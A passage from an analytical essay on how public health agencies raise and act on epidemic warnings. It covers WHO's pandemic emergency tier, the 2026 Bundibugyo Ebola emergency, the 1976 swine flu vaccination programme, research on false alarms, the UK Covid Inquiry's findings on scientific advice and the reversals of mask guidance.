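Whenever the director-general declares a PHEIC, he or she now also has to decide whether it is a pandemic emergency.

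This fixes a problem from 2020, when the PHEIC was WHO's highest alert but many governments were waiting for the word "pandemic", which the regulations neither used nor defined. The highest alert now contains that word and has legal criteria. The phrase "at high risk of" is probably the more important change, because it lets WHO issue that alert before hospitals are full. But the text gives no probability for "high risk", so two directors-general could read the same evidence differently. A measurable trigger agreed in advance would leave less room for such disagreement.

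The new tier does not solve the problem that the Ebola review identified in 2015. The review had asked for an intermediate alert below the PHEIC, because WHO could only declare a full emergency or none. WHO replied that member states could discuss the idea. Devex, an international development news site, reported that a later draft of the amendments included an "early action alert" for events that fell short of a PHEIC. The article on declaring emergencies that member states adopted has no such alert. An earlier review committee had reasonably doubted that an intermediate level would make countries follow WHO's advice, but the same doubt applies to the new, higher level. Governments may also now take an ordinary PHEIC less seriously and wait for the higher alert.

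WHO's recommendations are still non-binding. New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* reports that eleven of the 196 countries party to the regulations rejected the amendments. The South Centre (2025), a policy organisation of developing countries, notes that the United States was one of them.

The first Ebola emergency under the amended rules went very differently from the one in 2014. On 17 May 2026 WHO declared a PHEIC over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, caused by the Bundibugyo type of Ebola virus. Ituri, the Congolese province at the centre of the outbreak, had 8 confirmed and 246 suspected cases. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports significant uncertainty about the true number of infections. It describes the gaps in the data as a reason for concern, because 8 of the first 13 samples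 were positive and two travellers with no apparent link had fallen ill in Uganda's capital. These findings suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had detected. Three days later the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 51 confirmed and almost 600 suspected cases.

The director-general declared the emergency before convening the Emergency Committee, which had never happened before, according to WHO (2026). The committee met two days later and agreed that this was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. The amendments probably contributed little to this speed. The 2005 regulations already told the director-general to consult the affected country first and then ask the committee for recommendations, so Chan could have acted similarly in 2014.

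A fast declaration didn't stop the epidemic. By 17 November, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Uganda, also covered by the declaration, had detected no new cases between 16 July and the committee's second meeting in August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). The two countries started from different positions, because the virus had been spreading undetected in Ituri for some time before the declaration, while Uganda's first two confirmed patients had both travelled from across the border. Armed conflict was also one of the biggest obstacles to containing the Congolese outbreak, according to *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (Cullinan, 2026). This type of Ebola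 had no approved vaccine or treatment when the emergency began, so health workers had to rely on finding patients, isolating them and tracing their contacts, which is very difficult in a war zone.

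## What false alarms cost the agencies that raise them

An agency that acts on small probabilities will usually turn out to have acted unnecessarily. Agencies have done damage by acting too soon or on too large a scale, though that risk may seem acceptable after the delays over Ebola and COVID-19. In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole country against an influenza epidemic that never came.

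### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary flu, but on 12 February the CDC's laboratory reported swine flu in four recruits, including the one who died. Neustadt and Fineberg put the final swine flu count at 13 sick and up to 500 infected in *The Swine Flu Affair*, their 1978 study of what followed.

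CDC scientists had good reasons to worry. The virus was passing between people, and hardly anyone under 50 was likely to have antibodies against it. Experts blamed a similar virus for the pandemic of 1918, which killed about half a million Americans. Many also believed that influenza pandemics came roughly once a decade, and the last had been in 1968. But investigators looked for the virus in the towns around Fort Dix, in other army camps and abroad, and found no sign that it was spreading anywhere else.

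The CDC's outside advisers on immunisation met on 10 March, but nobody at the meeting gave a figure for the chance of a pandemic. Most of them later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had privately put it at between 2 and 20 per cent. Three days after the meeting, David Sencer, the CDC's director, completed a memo that described widespread swine flu as "a strong possibility" and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months. By 15 March there was still no new evidence, but the health secretary, David Mathews, treated a pandemic as nearly certain and wrote to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

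President Gerald Ford announced the programme before the end of the month. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is an insider's account of what went wrong. Manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, which made people suspect that something was wrong with it. Soon after vaccinations began, three elderly people who had been vaccinated at the same clinic died. Investigators found no evidence that the vaccine was responsible, but the deaths dominated the news.

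Doctors then began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that often causes paralysis and can kill, in people who had received the vaccine. The syndrome also occurs without vaccination, so epidemiologists argued over whether there were more cases than usual or doctors were just looking harder. Most concluded that there were more cases. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine and nobody had found swine flu spreading. The government suspended the programme on 16 December, after about ten weeks. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

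Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of dying from the side effect at about one in two million, which implies some 20 deaths among the 45 million people vaccinated. Sencer and Millar point out that if swine flu had been spreading, this risk would have been tiny compared with the benefit. But it wasn't spreading, so the people vaccinated took the risk and got no benefit.

### Making a vaccine and using it

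Sencer told his superiors that they had two weeks to decide. The deadline was real for manufacturing. Companies grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished making the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not start again for several months.

No such deadline applied to injecting people. In *Reflections*, the chapter that sets out their conclusions, Neustadt and Fineberg argue that the government should have separated the two decisions. It could have made the vaccine at once and started mass vaccination only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. At odds of 2 to 20 per cent, making the vaccine was easily justified, because it would cost about $100 million and the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had each killed tens of thousands of Americans. The same odds were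 a much weaker argument for injecting everyone immediately, because storing the vaccine would have kept much of the benefit without the side effects.

On 10 March, one adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, had asked at what point the country should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but he got no answer. Neustadt and Fineberg think advisers should have to answer a general form of his question: "Which evidence would make us alter course to what?" Because nobody had answered it in 1976, Ford had no basis for changing his mind that summer, when there had still been no second outbreak. His officials kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, which was still true in July.

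Sencer's staff had considered a stockpile and rejected it. Immunity took two weeks to develop after an injection, clinics would need time to organise, and air travellers could carry the virus across the country in the meantime. State officials who doubted the programme later said they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months of a second outbreak. Suppose infections had doubled every five days. Two months is 12 doublings, or growth of about 4,100 times:

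100 infections at the trigger: 100 × 2^12 ≈ 410,000, or 0.2 per cent of the population

10,000 infections at the trigger: 10,000 × 2^12 ≈ 41 million, or 19 per cent of the population

A stockpile would therefore have worked only if officials had found the second outbreak early. They probably would have in 1976, when laboratories and doctors across the country were looking for swine flu. The same plan would have been much riskier in February 2020, when the United States was barely testing for COVID-19.

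The programme also damaged the CDC's reputation. A television network's science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion. Sencer had concentrated on the worst case, although nearly every expert he consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not. If he had planned for no pandemic, he would have had to consider side effects, lawsuits and accusations of crying wolf. Thirty years later, Sencer and Millar still thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives were at stake, but they accepted that the decision to start vaccinating based on the Fort Dix outbreak alone deserved serious debate.

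### The mild pandemic of 2009

On 11 June 2009, WHO declared that a new H1N1 influenza virus (swine flu) was causing a pandemic. Unlike the Fort Dix virus, it spread around the world, but it was much less deadly than governments had feared. Troy's *Heading Off the Next Pandemic* puts the US death toll at between 8,870 and 18,300, compared with 34,000 in the 1968 pandemic. WHO's worldwide count of about 18,500 included only deaths in confirmed cases and must be far too low, since the United States has about a twentieth of the world's people. By August 2010, WHO had declared the pandemic over.

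By then WHO was under attack. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, debated a critical report by the British MP Paul Flynn. In June 2010 the assembly announced that it had found "overwhelming evidence that the seriousness of the pandemic was vastly overrated by WHO" (PACE, 2010). It accused WHO, European health agencies and national governments of wasting large sums of public money and frightening people without cause, and criticised the secrecy of their decisions. Other critics went further and claimed WHO had rushed to declare a pandemic to help vaccine manufacturers.

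An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the study of the 1976 programme, reviewed WHO's response. CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* reports that the committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions. Infection Control Today's *Review Committee Supports WHO's Pandemic Response* quotes its other main conclusions, that WHO had performed well in many ways but had shown some shortcomings, and that the world was "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic. The assembly thought governments had done too much about a mild virus, while the committee worried that they could not have coped with a dangerous one.

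Inside Story reports that two senior Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed the declaration on WHO following its existing plans too rigidly, rather than on corruption. They also said WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic so that the disease no longer had to be widespread and severe. If they are right, the declaration correctly reflected how far the virus had spread but gave governments no information about how dangerous it was. Many governments had nevertheless ordered vaccine and prepared for a severe pandemic. WHO's new "pandemic emergency" partly addresses this problem, because its criteria cover severity as well as spread.

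### Britain's Omicron scenarios

In December 2021, Britain's pandemic modelling group, SPI-M-O, had to judge the severity of Omicron, a fast-growing variant of the COVID-19 virus. The group published scenarios in which deaths in England peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day if the government added no further restrictions. The government added none, and deaths peaked at under 300 a day.

Modellers reply, as the IEA did about its solar projections, that scenarios are not forecasts. Their scenarios rested on assumptions about the virus, vaccines, policy and behaviour, and *Chapter 5* says that people often mistake such scenarios for predictions. News coverage adds to the confusion by focusing on the most extreme result. When four groups produced scenarios for the winter of 2020, many outlets reported mainly the most pessimistic one. The chapter adds that nobody could know in November 2021 whether Omicron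 would be as mild in Britain as it seemed to be in South Africa, because the two countries differed in age structure, vaccination and earlier waves of infection.

This is a good defence of the highest scenario, but not of the lowest, which still had at least twice as many deaths as occurred. If the modellers did not know how severe Omicron was, their range should have included the possibility that it was mild. SAGE had made the opposite mistake in March 2020, when every doubling time in its range was longer than the true one. Part of the gap between the 2021 scenarios and actual deaths may be due to people becoming more careful before Christmas, which is hard to model.

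The scenarios also came without probabilities. A minister can compare a 5 per cent chance of disaster with an action threshold, but can't do that if told only that a disaster is possible. When Mathews asked in 1976 how likely a pandemic was, an official answered "unknown", and Mathews concluded that he had to act.

### Who gets the blame

It is easy to tell who raised a false alarm. Sencer signed the memo, Ford announced the programme, and anyone could see what it cost and whom it had harmed. The harm from a delay is spread across many people, most of whom will never know that earlier action might have saved them. Officials can also blame the virus, other governments or the lack of data. An official who cares mainly about keeping his job therefore has a reason to wait.

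Dismissals are weak evidence for this theory. Sencer lost his job soon after a new president took office, which may have made it easier to remove him. Margaret Chan led WHO during both the 2009 alarm and the 2014 delay over Ebola, and remained director-general until 2017.

The officials of 1976 also expected blame if they did nothing. One of Sencer's colleagues asked him to imagine the public learning, after a deadly pandemic, that the government had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Mathews said that no politician could tell voters afterwards that he had declined to act because the chance was only 2 or 5 per cent. A CDC staff member called it "a no-win situation" because people would be angry about either a wasted programme or a missed pandemic.

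Inaction looked dangerous in 1976 because it could also have been blamed on someone. Everyone could picture another 1918, and someone would have had to reject a written proposal. Failing to warn of a volcanic eruption is similarly easy to blame on someone, because the eruption happens on a known day. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that failures to warn before eruptions at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. The incentive to wait is probably strongest in a slowly recognised epidemic, where there is no such known day and officials can put off a decision week after week without ever formally refusing to act.

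Criticism of one alarm can also delay the next. WHO hesitated over Ebola for several reasons, including criticism of its response to the 2009 flu pandemic, so nobody can say how much of the delay that criticism caused. But if it added even a few weeks, it did more harm than the wasted vaccine.

### Whether people stop listening

People might plausibly ignore an agency after false alarms. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Some counties have many more false alarms than others, so researchers can compare them.

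*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found the largest effect. It compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher when the ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. But casualty figures don't show whether people ignored the warnings, and the areas may have differed in other ways.

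*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) surveyed people about what they had done during a recent warning. Those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but the correlation was only about −0.2, so the false alarm ratio accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in sheltering. People also had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of all warnings were false in most areas. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people from sheltering if they hadn't noticed them, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

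A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such effect. In a survey of about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to act. The comparison is limited because the ratio averaged about 87 per cent, so few counties had reliable warnings. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a Japanese survey of 419 people, also found no significant effect.

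Experiments can rule out differences between places as an explanation. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) reports a game in which people in Britain could pay for protection against extreme weather. Some players, chosen at random, received a forecast that raised a false alarm in 48 per cent of rounds instead of 13 per cent. These players later spent less on protection when they received a warning. But the effect was small compared with that of the probability stated in the forecast. Even after many false alarms, players still spent more when the stated risk was higher.

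Together, these studies suggest that a cry-wolf effect exists but is usually modest. How far this applies to pandemics is uncertain. People in tornado country hear warnings every year and lose a few minutes by sheltering, whereas a pandemic alarm may come once in a decade and close their workplace for months. The reason for the false alarm may matter too. Many people in Trainor's survey distinguished between a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen and a warning that had never been justified. Nautilus describes the second kind in Carnation, Washington, where sirens had repeatedly gone off for no reason. One resident said that next time she would wait to find out whether the danger was real.

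Agencies should include this loss of trust when they weigh the harm of a false alarm. In the earlier example, a £10 billion measure would prevent £200 billion of harm. Suppose a false alarm costs another £10 billion because fewer people respond to the next warning. The action threshold then rises from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. The agency would raise fewer alarms, but it would still act on evidence far short of proof.

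## How warnings are lost between advisers and decision-makers

An agency's correct and timely warning may still change nothing, because somebody else has the power to act. Denison (2023), in *'UK was woefully unprepared'*, reports Whitty's evidence that scientists told then prime minister Boris Johnson in early February 2020 that COVID-19 could kill 100,000 to 300,000 people. Johnson announced a lockdown about seven weeks later.

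### What ministers knew in February 2020

In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the Inquiry's findings about political decisions, Hallett says all four governments of the UK knew that up to 80 per cent of the population would catch the virus in the reasonable worst case. She thinks they should have sped up their response once their advisers knew that the virus had spread beyond China and that many more people in China were seriously ill than it reported. They didn't, and she calls February "a lost month", as the Independent Panel had done for the world as a whole.

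Johnson did not chair the emergency committee COBR until 2 March. Neither COBR nor the cabinet met during the school holiday in mid-February, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine. The Inquiry attributes Johnson's lack of urgency to his other priorities and his optimism that the virus would come to nothing. An epidemic that doubles every three days grows about 650-fold in four weeks, the time from early February to 2 March.

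The health department was also assuring ministers that the country was ready. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls these assurances misleading, because Britain had little testing capacity and couldn't see how far the virus had spread. If ministers believe that officials have a good plan for a possible pandemic, they have little reason to do more. The assurances may therefore have done more damage than a mistaken forecast, since they made even an accurate warning seem less urgent.

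The 80 per cent figure was also easy to set aside. It was a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. It came with no probability or date, and ministers could not tell from it which decision they had to make that week. Officials had been familiar with a similar scenario for influenza for years.

### Advisers who did not know what ministers wanted

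Volume II of the Inquiry's report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), traces how advice passed from scientists to ministers. Hallett thinks that SAGE gave high-quality advice, but that the government made it less useful by never clearly stating its aims or which measures it had ruled out.

John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, said that the modelling group SPI-M-O was slow to model lockdowns in detail. He hadn't known whether ministers would find "such radical measures" politically acceptable, so the group spent less time on them in early March than it should have. Ministers were unlikely to choose a policy that nobody had modelled, so each side was waiting for a signal from the other. Robert Hoyle, a Welsh government scientist, asked at his first advisory meeting what the strategy was and was told, in effect, that it was to reduce harm.

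The Government Office for Science, which provides SAGE's secretariat, told the Inquiry that some witnesses wrongly assumed that if a policy wasn't adopted, SAGE hadn't considered it. It says that in February and early March SAGE carefully examined whether voluntary measures could bring the reproduction number below 1. This is compatible with Edmunds's account, because SAGE could discuss stopping the epidemic in principle while its modellers put off the detailed work that a minister would need before ordering people to stay at home.

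The scientists heard almost nothing back. Vallance and Whitty handled all contact with ministers, and Edmunds says they took great care not to repeat what ministers had said. This protected the advice from political pressure but left the scientists guessing whether anyone had used their work. James Rubin, who chaired SAGE's group on behaviour, said advice seemed to vanish into "a black hole". Ministers also rarely questioned the scientists directly.

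SAGE's minutes gave a consensus view and usually left out dissent. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, thought this gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice. He argued that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person. Medley estimated that reaching consensus caused a delay of two days at most, and Hallett considers that worthwhile. If infections double every three days, they grow by about 60 per cent in two days, so the delay matters, but much less than a wrong estimate of the doubling time.

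The greater danger of consensus was false confidence. In mid-March, Medley and Ferguson privately feared that the epidemic was growing faster than SAGE estimated, but the minutes still gave the slower rate. Officials could hear disagreements by attending meetings as observers, as Ben Warner, an adviser in Johnson's office, did from 20 February. Hallett doubts that observers always felt able to challenge the minutes. She wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and why it is uncertain. SAGE did this only occasionally, and Whitty now thinks it should have done so from the beginning.

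Even clear advice can fail if the reader can't follow it. On 22 July 2020, four months after the first lockdown began, Vallance wrote in his private diary that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times". The diary may be harsher than his considered opinion, because he wrote it to relieve stress at the end of long days. He told the Inquiry that Johnson was not unique, and Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material. Hallett recommends a short course on scientific and modelling concepts for decision-makers at the start of an emergency. By then an epidemic may already be doubling, so it would make more sense to teach ministers when they take office.

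The government also rearranged its committees at a critical time. SAGE had reported to COBR, but in mid-March new ministerial groups took over much of COBR's work, and Vallance found it less clear how scientific advice reached them. The government replaced these groups in May. In Northern Ireland, the health department's chief scientific adviser was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March, and nobody summarised SAGE's discussions for ministers there.

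Ministers made it harder to see how responsibility was divided by saying they were "following the science". They used some version of the phrase at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, thought they used it as a shield when their decisions were unpopular. Johnson told the Inquiry he had realised by 28 February that only elected politicians could settle many of the moral and political questions, but his government kept using the phrase.

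The UK Government (2026) replied to the Inquiry on 25 March that it "broadly agrees" with Hallett's recommendations. It has updated its crisis handbook to propose two cabinet committees for a major emergency, one for strategy and one for operations. It has also arranged for the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to observe SAGE from the start, and is updating its register of experts. It has promised to publish SAGE's papers only "as and when appropriate".

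Hallett's five formal recommendations on scientific advice would do more to improve the committees than to improve communication between scientists and ministers. They cover the independence of Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, attendance at SAGE, the choice of experts, publication, and support for participants. None requires ministers to tell advisers their objectives, although Hallett discusses the problem at length and lists clear objectives among her general lessons. In an earlier reply to the Inquiry, the government proposed two-way feedback between experts and officials. That would help, but advisers could get feedback on their papers and still not know whether a lockdown is politically possible.

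### What Imperial's Report 9 added

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson's group at Imperial College published Report 9, which compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic and protect the people most at risk, while suppression would bring the reproduction number below 1 and keep it there.

If nobody did anything, the model projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The best form of mitigation combined isolating cases, quarantining their households and keeping people over 70 away from others. It would halve the deaths, but about 250,000 people in Britain would still die, and at the peak patients would need about eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. Only suppression, in which the whole population reduced contact, would keep demand within capacity, and it would possibly have to last until a vaccine arrived in 18 months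 or more. Governments could relax the measures at times. In the report's example, restrictions would start when weekly intensive care admissions reached 100 and stop when they fell to 50.

SAGE already knew the figure of half a million deaths in an unchecked epidemic, because it followed from the death rate Imperial had estimated in February. But Report 9 also projected what would happen under a policy much like the one Britain was pursuing. Earlier plans had assumed about half as much demand for intensive care, and the Imperial group raised its estimate based on patients in Italy and Britain. A projection that the government's own plan would fail was much harder to dismiss than one of an unchecked epidemic, which ministers could call unrealistic because the government obviously intended to act.

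Report 9 probably didn't change British policy by itself. The Inquiry concludes that by 13 March it was already clear that the country had several times more cases than the government had thought, and that hospitals could be overwhelmed even if the spread was slowed. The modellers had also shared preliminary results with officials before publication. The report showed convincingly that mitigation would fail, but not how soon, and it still assumed a reproduction number of 2.4, which was probably too low.

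### General and specific warnings

Roberta Wohlstetter argued in 1962 that American analysts had plenty of relevant signals before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor but couldn't pick them out from the irrelevant ones. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, drew a different lesson in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), which compared intelligence failures with successes. He found that general warnings were common before both and seldom led to action. Leaders acted when a warning was specific and timely and when they were willing to listen to it.

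He mainly contrasts Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Pearl Harbor, American commanders knew war with Japan was likely, but not where or when it would begin. Before Midway, navy codebreakers believed that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway Island. To test this, they had the garrison radio a false report that it was short of fresh water, and they soon intercepted a Japanese message saying AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted the codebreakers and had his aircraft carriers waiting.

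Dahl applied the same argument to the pandemic in *The COVID-19 Intelligence Failure* (2023). Experts and intelligence agencies had warned for years that a pandemic would come, but the specific warnings about COVID-19 were late and insufficient, and they reached an administration averse to scientific advice. The journalist Bob Woodward reports that on 28 January 2020 Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, told President Trump that the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. Trump restricted travel from China three days later, but he did not begin a large national effort to test people or prepare hospitals. O'Brien had warned him early and bluntly, but didn't say what would happen by when, or what the president should order.

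Britain's experience fits Dahl's theory fairly well. The 80 per cent scenario was a general warning and changed little, while projections that hospitals would overflow under the existing policy helped change that policy within days. But ministers also had much more evidence by mid-March, including television pictures from Italian hospitals, so the form of the warning can't explain the whole difference. The part of the theory about receptive leaders is also difficult to test, because it is hard to judge whether a leader is receptive without knowing what he later did.

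The theory has a more serious limitation for exponential threats. Unlike the Japanese fleet that the codebreakers were tracking, an epidemic doubles in size while experts work out where it is going, so leaders who act only on specific warnings will act late. Advisers can reduce the delay by giving specific warnings before they have proof, such as "We think there is a one in four chance that intensive care will be full by 10 April, and to prevent that you would have to act by 10 March." Such a warning can still be wrong. Whitty's forecast of 18 March for London's intensive care was specific but used a doubling time that was too long.

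### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett estimates that a lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* attributes the figure to Ferguson's team at Imperial. The figure closely matches the result of a model that Edward Knock and colleagues there published in 2021. They used data on deaths, hospital patients and test results to estimate how transmission changed in each region of England, then reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier. Modelled deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 per cent range of 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown might have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 people.

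A reader who knows about the three-day doubling time might expect a larger effect. At that rate infections grow fivefold in a week, so locking down a week earlier would prevent about 80 per cent of deaths:

1 − 1/2^(7/3) ≈ 0.80

A 48 per cent reduction implies that infections only about doubled during the week, since 1/(1 − 0.48) is roughly 1.9. The estimate therefore seems to allow for a sharp slowdown after 16 March, when the government asked people to avoid unnecessary contact.

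Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, two Oxford researchers, object that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as established history. Heneghan was one of the scientists Johnson met in September 2020 to hear dissenting views. Their objection is fair for some of the Inquiry's wording. Hallett's statement says "the evidence suggests" the reduction, but the shorter summary says modelling "shows" it, and neither gives a range.

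It is unclear how much the legal order added to what people were already doing. Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, used the dates of deaths to work out when people had caught the virus, and concluded that infections were probably falling before 23 March. If he is right, the lockdown itself saved fewer lives than the model implies. But then the advice of 16 March and people's own caution must have been very effective, and starting them earlier would also have saved many lives. Hallett similarly argues that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

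A writer in UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry ignored studies in which the costs of lockdown far exceeded its benefits, and that Hallett contradicts herself by saying she doesn't advocate lockdowns while regretting that this one came late. The first complaint is reasonable, because a count of deaths avoided can't alone show that a policy was worthwhile. The Inquiry is examining the economic and social effects separately. The second complaint is weaker, because someone who dislikes lockdowns could still prefer an early one if it could be shorter. If infections had been 1.9 times lower when lockdown began and had then halved every 11.5 days, as London's hospital admissions did, the country would have reached the same low level after a lockdown about 11 days shorter.

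### Health officers who could give the order

On 16 March, the day Johnson asked people to avoid unnecessary contact, health officers in the San Francisco Bay Area ordered nearly seven million people to stay at home. It was the first such order in the United States. California law allows a county's health officer, a doctor rather than an elected politician, to issue orders to control an infectious disease. The officers of six counties and the city of Berkeley agreed on the joint order over a weekend, and it took effect just after midnight. California's governor issued a statewide order three days later, and Britain followed on 23 March.

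The health officers' evidence was not much clearer than that of Britain's advisers. Their area had about 260 confirmed cases, or roughly 40 per million people, compared with roughly 30 per million in Britain the next day. Neither place was testing enough for these figures to mean much. But the officers understood the danger and could sign the order themselves, so they didn't have to guess what a politician would accept, write a consensus paper or wait for a committee.

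Legal power wasn't enough by itself, since Los Angeles County's health officer had the same authority as those in the Bay Area but did not order people home until 19 March, the same day as the governor. Sara Cody, Santa Clara County's health officer, had been dealing with known local transmission since late February and had already banned large gatherings, which probably made her readier to act. The Bay Area had a fairly mild first wave, but its large technology companies had sent many employees home before the health officers' order, so nobody can attribute the result to the officers alone.

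Seven jurisdictions were able to act without waiting for Washington or Sacramento because the US public health system is so fragmented. Dahl considers that fragmentation one reason the country handled the pandemic badly, and a virus that is out of control in one county will soon reach the next. A national body with the same powers as these jurisdictions could act faster across the whole country, but it could also impose the same mistake on everyone.

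The main risk of letting the same official advise and decide is that a health officer, who knows mainly about disease, may underestimate the harm restrictions cause. Voters also can't remove the officer directly. The Bay Area's order was set to last three weeks, but the officers extended it themselves. In May 2020, Elon Musk reopened Tesla's car factory in Alameda County, defying the local order, and the county soon reached an agreement with the company. In February 2021, the US Supreme Court blocked Santa Clara County's ban on indoor worship.

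Officers who give orders also become targets. Cody received threats and needed police protection, and other health officers in California resigned. By September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws weakening public health powers, according to a KFF Health News count. An agency that uses its authority boldly in one emergency may lose it before the next.

In Northern Ireland, the chief medical officer, Michael McBride, advised ministers while also helping to run the health department, and said it could seem as if he was wearing "two hats". Hallett found it hard to see how his advice could be independent of his department's interests, and recommended making the post purely advisory. Combining the roles did not speed up the response, because McBride had responsibilities for health policy but could not order a lockdown as a Californian health officer could.

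A government could get much of the Bay Area's speed with less of the risk by letting health officers impose only short orders. An order might lapse after ten days unless elected politicians renewed it. If infections are doubling every three days, acting ten days earlier prevents about a tenfold increase. Politicians would still have to weigh the damage to schools and businesses, but the restrictions would already be in force while they did so.

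## Why public advice was reversed, and what reversals did to trust

Most of what an agency asks of people in an epidemic is voluntary, so compliance depends on whether they believe the agency. In 2020 the CDC and WHO changed what they told the public about masks, how COVID-19 spreads and how much danger people were in. New evidence justified some of these changes, while others corrected statements in which officials had claimed more than the evidence supported at the time.

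### Masks

On 31 January 2020, the CDC (2020) told reporters that it did not recommend face masks for the general public and that the virus was "not spreading in your communities". According to CNN (2020), it repeated the advice on 12 February and described talks with manufacturers about supplies for health workers. On 29 February, Jerome Adams, the US surgeon general, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that they were "NOT effective" in protecting the public and that health workers needed them (10News, 2020).

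Those reasons are hard to believe together. If a mask protects a nurse, it presumably gives a shopper some protection too. Adams could have explained that nurses spend hours close to sick patients and learn to fit their masks properly, but his tweet didn't.

The CDC reversed its advice on 3 April. Its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* asked people to cover their faces in shops and other places where they could not keep their distance. The CDC still reserved surgical masks and N95 respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter out at least 95 per cent of test particles) for health workers. Live Science's *Everyone should wear face 'masks' in public, CDC now recommends* reports that Adams admitted that day that the guidance had been "confusing to the American people". President Trump announced the recommendation and said he wouldn't follow it himself.

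The CDC said it changed its mask advice in April because of new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, and it listed seven studies. Two had appeared within the previous eight days, one on a nursing home near Seattle and one on Singapore. But the first study on the list reported a case in Germany that the CDC had already discussed on 31 January. At that time, the CDC gave symptomless spread as one of its reasons for a two-week quarantine of 195 people flown home from Wuhan, the first federal quarantine in over 50 years. So it was willing to confine people partly because of this risk two months before it reconsidered its advice on masks.

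The seven studies raised the estimate of how many healthy-looking people were infectious, and therefore of how much good masks might do if they worked, but none of them tested masks. The higher estimate was an honest reason to start recommending masks. It doesn't excuse Adams's statement that masks were not effective, because he had little evidence either way and presented that lack of evidence as proof that they didn't work.

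Concern for hospital supplies was also a good reason, but it applied only to medical masks. The CDC could have suggested homemade coverings in late February without reducing those supplies. A measure that costs almost nothing and that people can drop at any time is worth recommending under the action threshold, C/H, even if it will probably achieve little.

WHO changed its advice on 5 June, nine weeks after the CDC. WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) asked governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading widely and people couldn't keep apart. WHO still found "no direct evidence" that masks on healthy people in the community prevented infection, but it no longer required such evidence. It cited studies of symptomless spread, observations from countries where people already wore masks, people's preferences and the difficulty of keeping a distance.

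WHO had not applied that requirement evenly. In the same document, it advised health workers in affected areas to wear a medical mask throughout their shift, although no study had tested whether this prevented COVID-19. Most of its expert group thought that protecting staff and patients mattered more than the missing evidence. WHO also required less evidence for the possible harms of public masks than for their possible benefits, listing a false sense of security among the likely disadvantages without citing a study.

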